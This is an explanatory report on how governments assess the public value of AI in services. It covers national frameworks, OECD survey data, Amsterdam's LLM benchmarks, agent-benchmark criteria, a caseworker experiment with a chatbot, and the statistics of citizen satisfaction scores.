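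That is a good defence of impact assessments, which officials carry out before a system is in use, when there is little to measure. But if value emerges from deliberation, citizens have to take part, and the 2024 review found that they were absent. Officials who go through a list of public values among themselves may produce a careful document without learning what claimants want. The defence is also much weaker for systems already in use, because the minutes of separate discussions in two cities will not show which city's chatbot serves people better.

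Some researchers prefer fewer, compulsory measures. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) deals with openly available AI systems that any government can adopt. It recommends a small set of indicators on which every applicant or deployer could report, covering social value, economic value, risk, long-term sustainability and the health of the community that maintains the software. These indicators would make comparison possible but would miss whatever is specific to one service. They would also leave open what counts as social value, and the paper says that how to measure broader public value consistently is still unresolved.

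## What do governments ask their agencies to measure?

Researchers have not settled how to measure public value, but governments have already written their own instruments setting out what agencies should ask, record or publish. Some cover benefit to citizens (signs that a service has left people better off). Others cover risk to citizens (the harm a system could do), and others cover only compliance (whether an agency has taken the required steps).

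| Instrument | Whom it covers | Force | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Public Value Framework (2019) | Central government departments | The Treasury expected departments to put it in their plans; current use is unclear | Whether a department works in ways that make good results likely |
| US customer experience rules | Federal services with many users or a large effect on them | Mandatory, with quarterly reports | Benefit, as users perceive it |
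| US memorandum on federal AI use (2025) | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Mandatory: comply, obtain a waiver or stop | Risk to citizens |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions | Mandatory before deployment, with published results | Risk to citizens, and compliance |
| OECD Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government | National governments | Voluntary | Whether policies and institutions exist |

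### The UK's Public Value Framework

British assessments of value for money traditionally compared what a department spent with what it produced. In HM Treasury's *Delivering better outcomes for citizens*, a review from 2017, Michael Barber proposed that the Treasury should also talk to departments about outcomes. Barber, a former head of the prime minister's Delivery Unit, credited Mark Moore's work among others when he explained the plan in Civil Service Quarterly's *Getting full value from government spending* (2019). The Treasury published the resulting Public Value Framework in March 2019. It has four pillars:

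- **Pursuing goals:** the department knows what it wants to achieve and monitors whether it is on course.
- **Managing inputs:** it has its finances under control.
- **Engaging users and citizens:** it involves the people who use a service and convinces taxpayers that the money is well spent.
- **Developing system capacity:** it can keep delivering in the long term.

In the Treasury's public value framework, the engagement pillar corresponds roughly to the legitimacy corner of Moore's strategic triangle, and the system capacity pillar to the operational corner. Assessors work through questions under each pillar, but they do not calculate how much value a programme has produced. According to Civil Service World's *Public value framework to become 'part of the culture' in departments*, the framework covers what a public body should do between receiving its money and delivering results. The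 UK government's *Literature Review Paper 2* (2025) distinguishes public value as an outcome from public value as a process, and the Treasury's questions are about the latter. A department with clear goals that listens to its users is more likely to build a useful AI system, but good ratings for its goals and engagement are not evidence that it has built one.

After five pilots, the Treasury told departments to write the public value framework into their published plans and choose weaknesses to work on. Departments picked from 35 elements and worried most about their ability to monitor progress on their own objectives, according to Civil Service World's *Public value framework*. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury also chose legitimacy with the public and taxpayers, according to Civil Service World's *Fresh crop of Single Departmental Plans emerges*.

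It is unclear how much departments still use the framework in 2026. In its *Spending Review 2020* (2020), HM Treasury kept the framework for diagnosing delivery problems but used separate outcome metrics to track results. Government auditors noted Barber's review as a positive development in 2018, but according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2024), they had not found an enduring planning system that any incoming government could rely on.

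### The US customer surveys

American federal rules come closer to requiring agencies to ask citizens whether a service helped them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets these rules in Section 280 of its Circular A-11. *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (OMB, 2025) gives the timetable for 2026. OMB defines customer experience as people's perceptions of their dealings with an agency and their overall satisfaction with them. It treats measures of experience as equal in importance to financial and operational measures.

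The heaviest duties fall on High Impact Service Providers, programmes that OMB selects because they have very many users or greatly affect their users' lives. Each provider must pick at least one priority service a year, survey people who have just used it, and send OMB the results every quarter for publication. The previous year's edition required two priority services.

That edition, OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2024), lists the required questions. People first rate a statement that they trust the agency to deliver on its mission, using either a thumbs up or down or a scale. People who give the highest rating then choose from a list what made the difference, and everyone else chooses what could have been better. The list must cover effectiveness ("My need was addressed"), ease and the time taken. Where relevant, it must also cover whether the person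 understood what was happening, was treated fairly and found the staff helpful. The survey ends with a space for comments.

None of these questions is directly about satisfaction, although satisfaction is part of OMB's definition. Ease appears only as one of the reasons a person can select, so the survey does not collect an ease rating from everyone. The 2025 edition leaves the wording to separate OMB guidance, so the questions agencies use in 2026 may differ.

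An agency's trust score also depends on which ratings count as trust. Suppose 100 people answer the trust statement on a five-point scale, and 40 choose 5, 30 choose 4, 15 choose 3 and the other 15 choose 1 or 2. The agency's score is 40% if only a 5 counts, 70% if a 4 counts as well, and 85% if a 3 does too. Under the 2024 rules, OMB agreed with each agency which ratings counted, so anyone comparing two agencies' percentages needs to know which ratings each agency counted.

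The surveys have gaps that matter for AI. OMB generally wants agencies to ask within 48 hours of an interaction, when people remember it well but may not yet have felt its consequences. Michigan accused Grant Bauserman of fraud more than a year after he began to collect benefits, so a survey at the start would have recorded only how the application went. The surveys also miss people who never reached the service or gave up on it, unless the agency surveys people at several points along the way. The 2024 edition did recommend that agencies track where people drop out of online services.

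The required questions do not mention AI either. If an agency moves half of its callers to a chatbot and its trust score falls by five points, the survey alone will not show whether the chatbot caused the drop. OMB recommended in 2024 that agencies break down results by channel. That would help, though people who choose a chatbot may differ from people who phone.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, has recommended that OMB set numerical targets and deadlines for improving customer experience. Political emphasis on customer experience, however, has weakened. *CX Is MIA In This Year's PMA* (2025), an analysis by the research and consulting firm Forrester, reports that the President's Management Agenda of December 2025 does not use the terms "customer experience" or "customer service". Section 280's survey requirement did not depend on that agenda, and OMB's 2026 calendar still included all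 four quarterly reports.

### The US rules on federal AI

Separate American rules deal with AI itself. The main one is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from OMB's director (Vought, 2025). It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and directed agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. It covers executive departments and independent regulators, but not AI in national security systems.

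The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact AI". This is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, liberties, privacy or safety, as the National Law Review summarises the definition. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt a minimum set of practices for such systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the practices:

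- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for adverse effects
- training for staff
- fail-safes that minimise harm
- a consistent appeal process
- a way for end users to give feedback

These practices mainly measure and control risk to citizens. They go further than a form completed in advance, because monitoring, appeals and feedback continue after launch. If Michigan had followed such rules, it would have had some of the information it lacked about appeals and wrongful accusations. But an agency could complete every item on the list for a system that helps nobody. Vought is less strict about benefits. He encourages agencies to look for AI that improves services and gives taxpayers value and, where practicable, to better track the performance of the AI they buy.

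FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and found that compliance varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and moved another four back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that there had been no independent review. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories and did not reply.

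Some agencies reclassified systems instead of changing them. The Department of Energy decided that two uses were no longer high-impact, one of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, so the requirements no longer applied. This may well have been correct, since an office assistant seldom decides anything about a citizen's rights. But because reclassifying a system can also reduce the number of non-compliant systems, a fall in that number is weak evidence that anyone is safer. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a required practice, though few agencies had used waivers by then.

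M-25-21 remained the basis of federal policy in the second half of 2026. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to June 2026, shows no replacement. In August, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* told agencies to apply the same choice between compliance and a waiver to AI in recruitment. OMB has also issued memoranda on buying AI (M-25-22) and on "unbiased AI principles" (M-26-04).

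### Canada's assessment, and what a risk score leaves out

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy a system that automates decisions, and must publish the results. The questionnaire's score places the system on one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. The assessment also checks whether the department is complying with the country's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey of its member governments, mostly rich democracies, describes the assessment as mandatory and still in use.

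An assessment of this kind measures risk to citizens, but it doesn't measure whether they were better off. Assessors would probably rate the invented fraud screen described earlier as high risk, because it can stop a family's income, and the invented housing chatbot as low risk, because it only gives information and an official can correct it. Both ratings would be reasonable. Yet the screen may wrongly suspect fewer people than the clerks did, while the chatbot puts off hundreds of entitled people a month.

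The ratings describe how much damage a mistake could do, which an agency needs to know when deciding how many safeguards to build. They do not count mistakes or compare the new arrangement with the old one. If the agency fixed the chatbot a year later and everyone it had put off got their money, the original score would be the same.

A published assessment gives outsiders a record of what the agency expected. The agency could learn more from it by checking its answers a year later against what had happened.

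A government can have strict rules for AI before deployment and still measure little afterwards. Canada reported to the OECD that it had no auditing process for AI and had not measured AI's impact in any of the four ways the survey listed. Chile reported having all three controls the OECD asked about (risk assessments, internal review committees and audits), but it also reported no impact measurement.

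### The OECD's framework

The OECD's framework is a non-binding guide for whole governments. It has three pillars. Enablers are what a government needs in order to adopt AI, such as skills, data, money and computing power. Guardrails are the rules and oversight that keep the use of AI trustworthy. Engagement means involving the public, users and other groups in decisions about AI.

A government that works through the framework learns which of these things it has, so the result is closer to an inventory of policies and institutions than to a measure of benefit or risk. The same is true of the AI maturity component in the OECD's Digital Government Index. It covers strategies, oversight bodies, transparency measures and how widely a government uses AI. A country can therefore raise its score by using AI in more areas of government, whether or not the new uses help anyone. The OECD also collects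 information about impact measurement, but does not list it as part of the maturity component.

### How far practice follows

That information is the best available picture of what governments do. It covers 36 OECD countries from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part, so the American rules described above do not show up in the results. Among the 36:

- 35 used AI in at least one area of government.
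- 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 conducted audits afterwards.
- 10 had measured the financial or non-financial impact of any AI use case.
- 15 engaged service users when putting AI into practice.
- 8 had mechanisms for citizens to give feedback or complain.

The OECD's report has small inconsistencies. Its country table marks nine countries as measuring use cases, but the text lists the number as ten. The text also gives both 15 and 16 as the number of countries engaging users, and the printed percentage, 42%, matches 15.

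Half of the countries told the OECD that they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings, nearly twice the share that had measured the impact of even one use. The OECD asks what evidence these governments are relying on. Some of it may come from suppliers, other countries or small trials. Relying on such evidence may be reasonable for a first purchase, but it is harder to defend once a system has been running for a year and the agency could look at its own results.

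The OECD counted forecasts as well as studies of what had happened, so fewer than ten governments may have looked back at a system in use. The figure of ten also covers only studies of specific uses. The OECD asked about effects across a sector, across government and on society as well, and by a count of its country table, 20 of the 36 governments reported at least one of the four types. The United Kingdom is listed only under effects across government, which is probably where it placed its trials of Copilot with civil servants.

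Countries that require a risk assessment in advance were somewhat more likely to have measured results, but with so few countries the difference could easily be chance. In the same table, five of the 14 countries that require an assessment had measured the results of a specific use of AI, compared with four of the 22 that do not.

Measurement is also weak for government digital projects in general. Only about one in four OECD countries evaluates the impact of its digital investments, and this weakness has carried over to AI projects.

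Some governments have acted since the survey period ended. The UK updated its guidance on evaluating the impact of AI in July 2025. Late that year, Australia began to require an impact assessment for certain uses of AI and set expectations for monitoring them. The OECD is also preparing a practical measurement guide. The figures in the next survey may therefore improve, but only if agencies carry out the studies.

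### Why measurement is weak

The OECD's 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* gives several explanations, including that governments lack well-defined frameworks for assessing AI in a standard way. Many systems are also one small part of a long administrative process, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

Comparing AI with human performance is also difficult. The OECD points out that some tasks would be impossible or far too slow without automation, so they have no human baseline. Where a baseline exists, the comparison is worth making, partly because it can reveal assumptions and biases in how people did the work before.

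Another difficulty is that little is recorded about how projects turn out. When the OECD tried to follow up on AI uses from its earlier publications, it found few updated reports on the results of pilots. Official inventories tend to list a project once, and its entry is seldom updated. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses, 58% were still in planning, piloting or development. Many of these projects may have had no results to measure yet, but a pilot is the easiest time to collect a baseline, and an agency that doesn't collect one will have nothing to compare later results with.

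In a 2025 assessment by the British government's science and technology department, which the OECD quotes, only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits and only 16% showed forecast costs. Some of the other 92% may have helped people without anyone recording it, and some may be too new to have helped anyone. But a government that knows neither the costs nor the benefits of most of its projects cannot tell which ones to expand, and the department drew much the same conclusion about the difficulty of cost-benefit analysis. The problem seems to be at least as common with generative AI. In a Deloitte survey covering 14 countries, 78% of government leaders reported difficulty in measuring its impact.

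Even the successes that the OECD presents as concrete and measurable are mostly measured by efficiency. In Peru, an AI system cut the time needed to draft protection measures for victims of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds. This could matter enormously to someone in danger, but the figure covers only the drafting. Whether victims received protection sooner also depends on the judge and the police. Austria's finance ministry attributed about €185 million in additional tax revenue in 2023 to its analytics centre. Like Michigan's penalty income, this total cannot show how many honest people came under suspicion.

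## Can an AI model be tested for public values before it is used?

Before any service exists, an agency choosing a large language model (LLM) can run several models through the same benchmark and compare their scores. But most benchmarks are in English and cover subjects such as general knowledge or programming, so they are of limited help to a Dutch city that wants to know whether a model will treat its residents fairly. The City of Amsterdam therefore put together its own collection of benchmarks, "Grip on LLMs". *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) explains how the city chose its values, turned them into tests and ran the tests on 31 models.

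### How Amsterdam chose its values

The city started with an advisory board of nine of its own experts, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025, seven of the nine answered a questionnaire. They first named the values that matter most when a government uses a language model, then rated ten listed values from 1 to 5. Inclusion ranked highest, with a 5 from six of the seven, followed closely by factuality, with a 5 from five. Cost averaged 3.7. Knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data came last.

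The board then met to work out what each value meant in practice. Members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was open about its limits, so the team made honesty a separate dimension from factuality. The board also agreed that inclusion meant responding consistently whatever the user's gender, religion, origin or other protected characteristic.

After these sessions and a check of what was feasible, the team chose six dimensions. Social bias and energy use ranked joint first and factuality third, followed by honesty, openness about training data, and cost. The team added two everyday tasks, simplifying official text and summarising documents. The questionnaire had included safety, but the collection does not test it. Samson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that users can get round a model's safeguards more easily in languages other than English.

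The team also interviewed 18 people across the city government about how they choose models. Even technically trained staff struggled to say what a score on a well-known benchmark meant for their own project. Interviewees added that they would be tempted to pick the model with the highest raw score and overlook one that worked just as well in practice and better suited the city's other values. The city's public overview therefore shows the quality scores as levels from 1 to 5.

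Finally, 429 users of the city's internal chat assistant answered similar questions. They put quality and factuality first by a large margin, and rated inclusion and sustainability far lower than the board had. Samson and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that people focused on finishing a task may not yet be aware of the wider risks. It is also possible that staff care most about accuracy because they are held responsible for mistakes, and that a board with an inclusion officer and a sustainability officer leans towards those values. The team used the survey mainly to check that it had missed nothing important, so it kept the board's ranking, but it recommends giving users more say in future versions.

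In the programme for PyData Amsterdam (2025), a programming conference, the team described its aim as finding a model that fits "the needs and values of the City and its citizens", but the board members, the interviewees and the chatbot users all worked for the city. Whose priorities should count is a political question, and residents had no chance to state theirs, even though they will receive the letters that these models help to write.

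### What each test covers

Each value became narrower on its way to becoming a score.

| Dimension | How the city tests it | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Ambiguous questions about age and disability; simulated hiring decisions that vary gender and origin | Most of the 16 protected grounds that the city recognises; decisions about residents |
| Energy use | Electricity used while the model answers | Seven commercial models, whose suppliers disclose too little |
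| Factuality | 300 multiple-choice questions translated from English | Dutch rules and city services |
| Honesty | 530 Dutch prompts that the model cannot or should not simply answer | Whether the model also refuses questions it could have answered |
| Training data | A label: open, described or closed | How good or representative the data are |
| Cost | Estimated cost of 1,000 prompts | Staff time for checking and correcting answers |

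The honesty prompts contain false assumptions, leave out necessary information, or require recent news, specialist expertise or the ability to see an image. One prompt concerns the first female prime minister of the Netherlands, although the country had never had one. The Swiss model Apertus 70B named a man, Dries van Agt, before partly correcting itself, which the team counted as a failure. Three language models judge the replies, and the team checked this method against human judgements.

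In the hiring test, the bias score is the largest gap between groups in the share of favourable decisions. The score depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a gap of 23 percentage points between genders when the prompts stated an applicant's gender, but no gap when they gave only a name. The overview reports the average, 0.12, which describes neither situation. A model that approved every applicant would get a perfect score, so a weak model can look fair because it hardly distinguishes between applicants.

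To test simplification, software compares the model's wording with a version that a person wrote. In an example from the study's appendix, people voting in person need a polling card and valid identification. In the model's version, translated here from Dutch, they need a polling card and "a real card that shows who you are". The words are simpler, but a reader could conclude that a passport is not accepted. The test also barely separates the models, since 27 of the 31 got the same level, 4 out of 5.

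### No model led on every dimension

These six models show how far the results diverge. Higher is better for factuality and honesty, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Worst of four bias scores | Cost (Mistral Small = 1) | Energy per 1,000 prompts (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 5.8 | unknown |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 10.3 | unknown |
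| Qwen3 32B | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.053 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.057 |
| GEITje 7B Ultra | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

GPT-5 led on factuality but admitted its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts. Samson and colleagues call this the lowest honesty score, but their detailed results show that four smaller models scored lower. GPT-4o, an older model, scored highest on honesty and was also the most expensive. GEITje, a small Dutch model, did poorly on facts and was the only one to reach level 5 for simplification. A city that cared most about published training data would probably look at Apertus, whose developers disclose theirs.

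Better models generally cost more and used more energy, but Mistral Small came close to the leaders on factuality and honesty at about a tenth of GPT-4o's cost. Bias had no clear relationship with cost, so an agency still needs to check expensive models for it.

Even the best model on honesty failed to admit its limits more than half the time. On prompts that called for specialist expertise, no model admitted its limits more than 12% of the time. Two newer Mistral models scored half as high on honesty as Mistral Small. Samson and colleagues suspect that developers now train models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. They think a model that is usually right but never admits doubt could be more dangerous than a mediocre one that does, because people have less reason to check the more accurate model.

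GPT-5 may behave better in normal use than it did in these tests, because the team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. Its low summarisation score on one set of news articles also looks like a fault in the set-up. It scored 0.34 there, when a far smaller model scored 0.65, but it did about as well as the other models on the other set.

The five levels can also make small differences look large. Samson and colleagues write that a difference of one percentage point seldom matters to a government's decision. But Mistral Small, which scores 0.70 for factuality, is on level 3, while Mistral Large 3, which scores 0.71, is on level 4. A manager who sees only the levels would think the larger model is clearly more accurate.

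### Benchmarks for AI agents

Amsterdam tested models on single prompts. Governments are also interested in agentic systems, or agents, which need a different kind of test. Two of the researchers who coded 91 papers on AI for public values have also worked on this problem. In January 2026, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on seven established theories of bureaucracy, automation and the adoption of technology to set minimum criteria for a useful benchmark:

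- Its tasks form a process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and the data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or fall under the same requirements.
- It reports what the agent costs to run.
- It reports fairness, such as whether the agent performs worse for some groups of people.

The first criterion matters because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent handles a benefit claim in five steps: reading the form, requesting missing documents, checking income, calculating the payment and writing the letter. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A benchmark that tested the steps separately would make the agent look much more reliable.

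Rystrøm and colleagues searched for papers on agent benchmarks and found about 1,300. They labelled 54 by hand, used these to refine the instructions for a language model, and had the model classify the rest. No benchmark met all the criteria. Fairness was the criterion reported least often, in 1.9% of the benchmark papers, while 20.7% reported cost and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court work, climate finance, logistics and security. The benchmarks would be of little help to an agency that wants an agent to handle benefit claims.

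The count of eight is fairly uncertain. In the papers labelled by hand, the language model applied the process criterion much too loosely, accepting 27% of papers where the researchers accepted 9%. It also applied the criterion of being specific to the public sector more strictly than they did. The finding that no benchmark met every criterion is more reliable, because a benchmark that did would have to report both cost and fairness, and the model's labels for those two matched the researchers' fairly well.

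Amsterdam's collection reports both cost and bias, which puts it ahead of almost everything in the review. Part of it uses real sentences from the city's communications, but the collection would still fail the criterion about processes.

### From a model's score to a service

Even a benchmark that met every criterion would describe only the AI system, which is just one part of the service people receive. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. They worked for non-profit organisations that help people apply for public benefits such as SNAP, the American programme once known as food stamps. The researchers gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's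 suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were right.

| Share of the chatbot's suggestions that were right | Share of the caseworkers' answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers a great deal, but even with a nearly perfect one they still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, because they often rejected correct suggestions. Raising the chatbot's accuracy from 80–93% to 96% or more improved the caseworkers' accuracy by only three percentage points. An agency that already has a fairly good model may therefore gain more by helping its staff judge the suggestions than by buying a better model.

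The caseworkers' impression of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). Wrong suggestions also made the caseworkers less accurate. Across the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they were right 18.5% of the time, compared with 38% for those working alone. On easy questions, accuracy fell by about two-thirds, although there were only four such questions. A benchmark would record each wrong suggestion as one model error, but would not show that it had led a trained person who probably knew the answer to abandon it.

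The form of the question also affects accuracy. A product from Nava, the company that built a chatbot for these caseworkers, got 85% of a sample of the questions right in multiple-choice form, but 76% when the researchers asked the same questions openly, as a client would. Caseworkers in the experiment also did not have to write their own prompts, and Gosciak and colleagues did not measure whether more clients received food stamps. A tool must also stay in use to help anyone. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which summarises an evaluation of the chatbot that included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, reports that use tended to decline and that successful adoption required continuing support from the organisation.

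Testing a model leaves much of a service untested, as Amsterdam's own chatbot shows. The Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam* entry, on a Dutch government website, describes an assistant for city employees that runs on an unmodified GPT-4o. The city has added Microsoft's filter for dangerous or unethical prompts and a second filter of its own, which looks for problems such as sensitive data and ethnic profiling. Staff also review stored prompts by hand, and the employee who asked a question is supposed to read the answer before using it. GPT-4o's test scores don't measure how well these safeguards work, and the experiment in Los Angeles gives some reason to doubt the employee's check.

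Some designs make a model's score less relevant. Many government chatbots first look up passages in official documents and give them to the model. This makes the model's own factual knowledge less important and the faithfulness of its answers to the documents more important. Amsterdam's board wanted a test of this with the city's own data, but no suitable Dutch benchmark existed.

As with the invented fraud screen, the harm from a model's mistakes also depends on the agency's rules, such as whether it keeps paying people during an appeal. Samson and colleagues do not know whether a model that does well in their tests would also treat people more fairly in fraud detection or benefits processing, and they consider this one of the most important open questions.

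### What early tests are good for

Benchmarks are useful even though they don't measure the whole service. They are cheap, an agency can repeat them whenever a supplier changes its model, and they reveal weaknesses before any citizen encounters them. Amsterdam aimed for only 100 to 1,000 items per test, partly to save energy, and ran the openly available models on a single graphics processor, while Gosciak and colleagues spent about three months recruiting and testing caseworkers. Speed is important because models go out of date quickly. By the time Amsterdam published its results, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5. The city can run the same tests on newer models, but a year-long study of a service may describe a model that is no longer in use.

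Samson and colleagues recommend using their overview to draw up a shortlist, then relying on tests on the actual task and the judgement of people who know the field. This seems right, and agencies can now base those tests more closely on their own services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used a language model to turn 2,781 pages of the British government's website into 22,066 questions and answers about matters such as benefits, tax and immigration. They also released software that can build a similar set from another government's website.

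The scoring method splits a model's reply into separate claims and checks each one against the official answer. Precision (*P*) is the share of claims that the official answer supports. Recall (*R*) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, capped at 1. The score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). For example, if the official answer has 8 facts and the model makes 12 claims, of which 6 are supported, then *P* is 0.5, *R* is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. A model therefore loses marks for leaving out facts and for adding unsupported claims.

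Without example answers to copy, the 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87, but each model's scores varied widely between questions, so its average is a poor guide to the answer a particular citizen would get. The models declined to answer less than 2% of the time and often gave a poor answer instead of indicating uncertainty, much as in Amsterdam. Declining so rarely would be fine if their answers were right, since the government's website covers every question.

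Automated scoring has its own errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.87, although its replies contained nearly 17 more claims than the official answers. A reply can score 0.87 only if about 77% or more of its claims are supported. That many extra claims could be counted as supported only if the model repeated itself or the judge, a small language model, accepted claims too easily. The test also goes out of date whenever the government changes a rule, and Majithia and colleagues plan regular updates.

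Such tests are most useful for ruling out bad models, because a serious failure is usually more informative than a good score. If a model gives worse answers about people from one country in a simple test, the agency has good reason to drop it or investigate, whereas a model that passes may still fail in use. But the pass mark should depend on how well the service already works. In Los Angeles, caseworkers on their own were right less than half the time, and even chatbots that were right only 53–73% of the time raised their accuracy by eight percentage points. Such chatbots would still mislead staff on questions they could have answered, which is a reason to reject them. But an agency that set its pass mark at 75% would reject them without finding out how accurate its caseworkers were on their own.

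## What does a citizen satisfaction score measure?

The obvious way to evaluate a running service is to ask the people who use it. Managers usually see the answers as one number, such as 4.2 stars or 79% satisfied. That number depends partly on how good the service was, but also on what people expected, how the agency ordered its questions, and who replied.

### Stars, scales and indices

The simplest measure is one question at the end of a chat, which people answer with stars or a thumbs up or down. It costs almost nothing, and people answer while they still remember the conversation. But someone may give one star because the chatbot misunderstood the question, was slow, or correctly told them they did not qualify. Suppose one chatbot tells students about a new grant that most of them can get, and another tells landlords that their subsidy has ended. The grant chatbot will probably get better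 ratings even if both give perfect answers.

Multi-item scales ask about several aspects of a service. The best known is SERVQUAL, which marketing researchers published in 1988. People rate each of its 22 statements, on matters such as reliability, responsiveness and empathy, first for what a good provider should offer and then for what they received. The score is the second rating minus the first. Using several items shows where a service falls short, and random errors in single answers partly cancel out. Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items on a scale belong together. This statistic approaches 1 as people's answers to the items become more strongly correlated, and the conventional minimum is 0.70.

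National indices put very different organisations on one scale. The American Customer Satisfaction Index, which covers federal agencies as well as companies, combines answers, each from 1 to 10, to three questions: how satisfied people are overall, how the service compared with their expectations, and how close it came to their ideal. It converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. With equal weights, answers of 8, 7 and 6 average 7, which converts to (7 − 1) / 9 × 100, or about 67. The actual index estimates its weights from the data. A tax office can compare its score with an airline's, although people can't choose their tax office and often get bad news from it. Because one of the questions asks about expectations, the index can also fall when people start to expect more from the same service.

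### Expectancy disconfirmation

Expectancy disconfirmation is the gap between the service a person expected and the service they perceived. In 1980, the marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out a model in which this gap helps determine satisfaction. Van Ryzin applied the model to public services in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004), using a survey of New Yorkers, and found that the gap mattered a good deal. He repeated the result in *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government* (2006), and other researchers reported similar findings from surveys in Georgia and England.

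A common way to write the model is:

*S* = *a* + *bE* + *cP* + *d*(*P* − *E*)

Here *S* is satisfaction, *E* is the performance a person expected and *P* is the performance the person perceived. The constant *a* is the starting level. The coefficient *b* is the direct effect of expectations. People who expect good service may judge the service they get more kindly. The coefficient *c* is the direct effect of perceived performance, and *d* is the effect of the gap between expected and perceived performance.

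In an invented example, *a* and *b* are zero and the other two coefficients are 0.5, so *S* = 0.5*P* + 0.5(*P* − *E*).

| Service | Expected | Perceived | 0.5*P* | 0.5(*P* − *E*) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax helpline | 8 | 7 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Housing chatbot | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The chatbot gets the higher score, although its users rate its performance lower than callers rate the helpline's. A finance ministry that rewarded satisfaction would fund the wrong service. The helpline could also raise its score to 4 by persuading callers to expect a 6 instead of an 8, without answering any call better.

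*Everything Is Relative* distinguishes expectations about what should happen from expectations about what will happen, and argues that many studies may find little net effect of expectations because they overlook this difference. A caller may believe that a tax office should answer within a minute but predict an hour on hold. If it answers after half an hour, the wait is shorter than she predicted but still far longer than she thinks it should be.

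### Why subtraction cannot separate the effects

Many researchers ask people for *E* and *P* and calculate the gap themselves. They then have no way to find *b*, *c* and *d*, because the equation can be rearranged as:

*S* = *a* + (*b* − *d*)*E* + (*c* + *d*)*P*

The data give two slopes, one for expectations and one for performance, and three unknown effects have to fit into them. In the invented example, the slope for *E* is −0.5 and the slope for *P* is 1. All of these explanations produce exactly those slopes:

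| *b* | *c* | *d* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Performance and the gap matter equally |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | The gap does not matter, but high expectations directly lower satisfaction |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Performance matters only through the gap, and high expectations directly raise satisfaction |

The three versions predict the same satisfaction for every person, so surveying a million more people would not help anyone choose between them.

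Some researchers leave out *E* and *P* and check only whether satisfaction rises with the gap. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) explains why this can give a false positive. The gap contains *P*, so it will usually rise with satisfaction even if expectations have no effect. This happened in research on employees, where studies that used the gap found that met expectations made people satisfied, but studies that kept *E* and *P* separate found that satisfaction followed people's experiences, whatever they had expected. The gap also hides the level of service, since a person who expected a 2 and got a 2 has the same gap as one who expected a 9 and got a 9.

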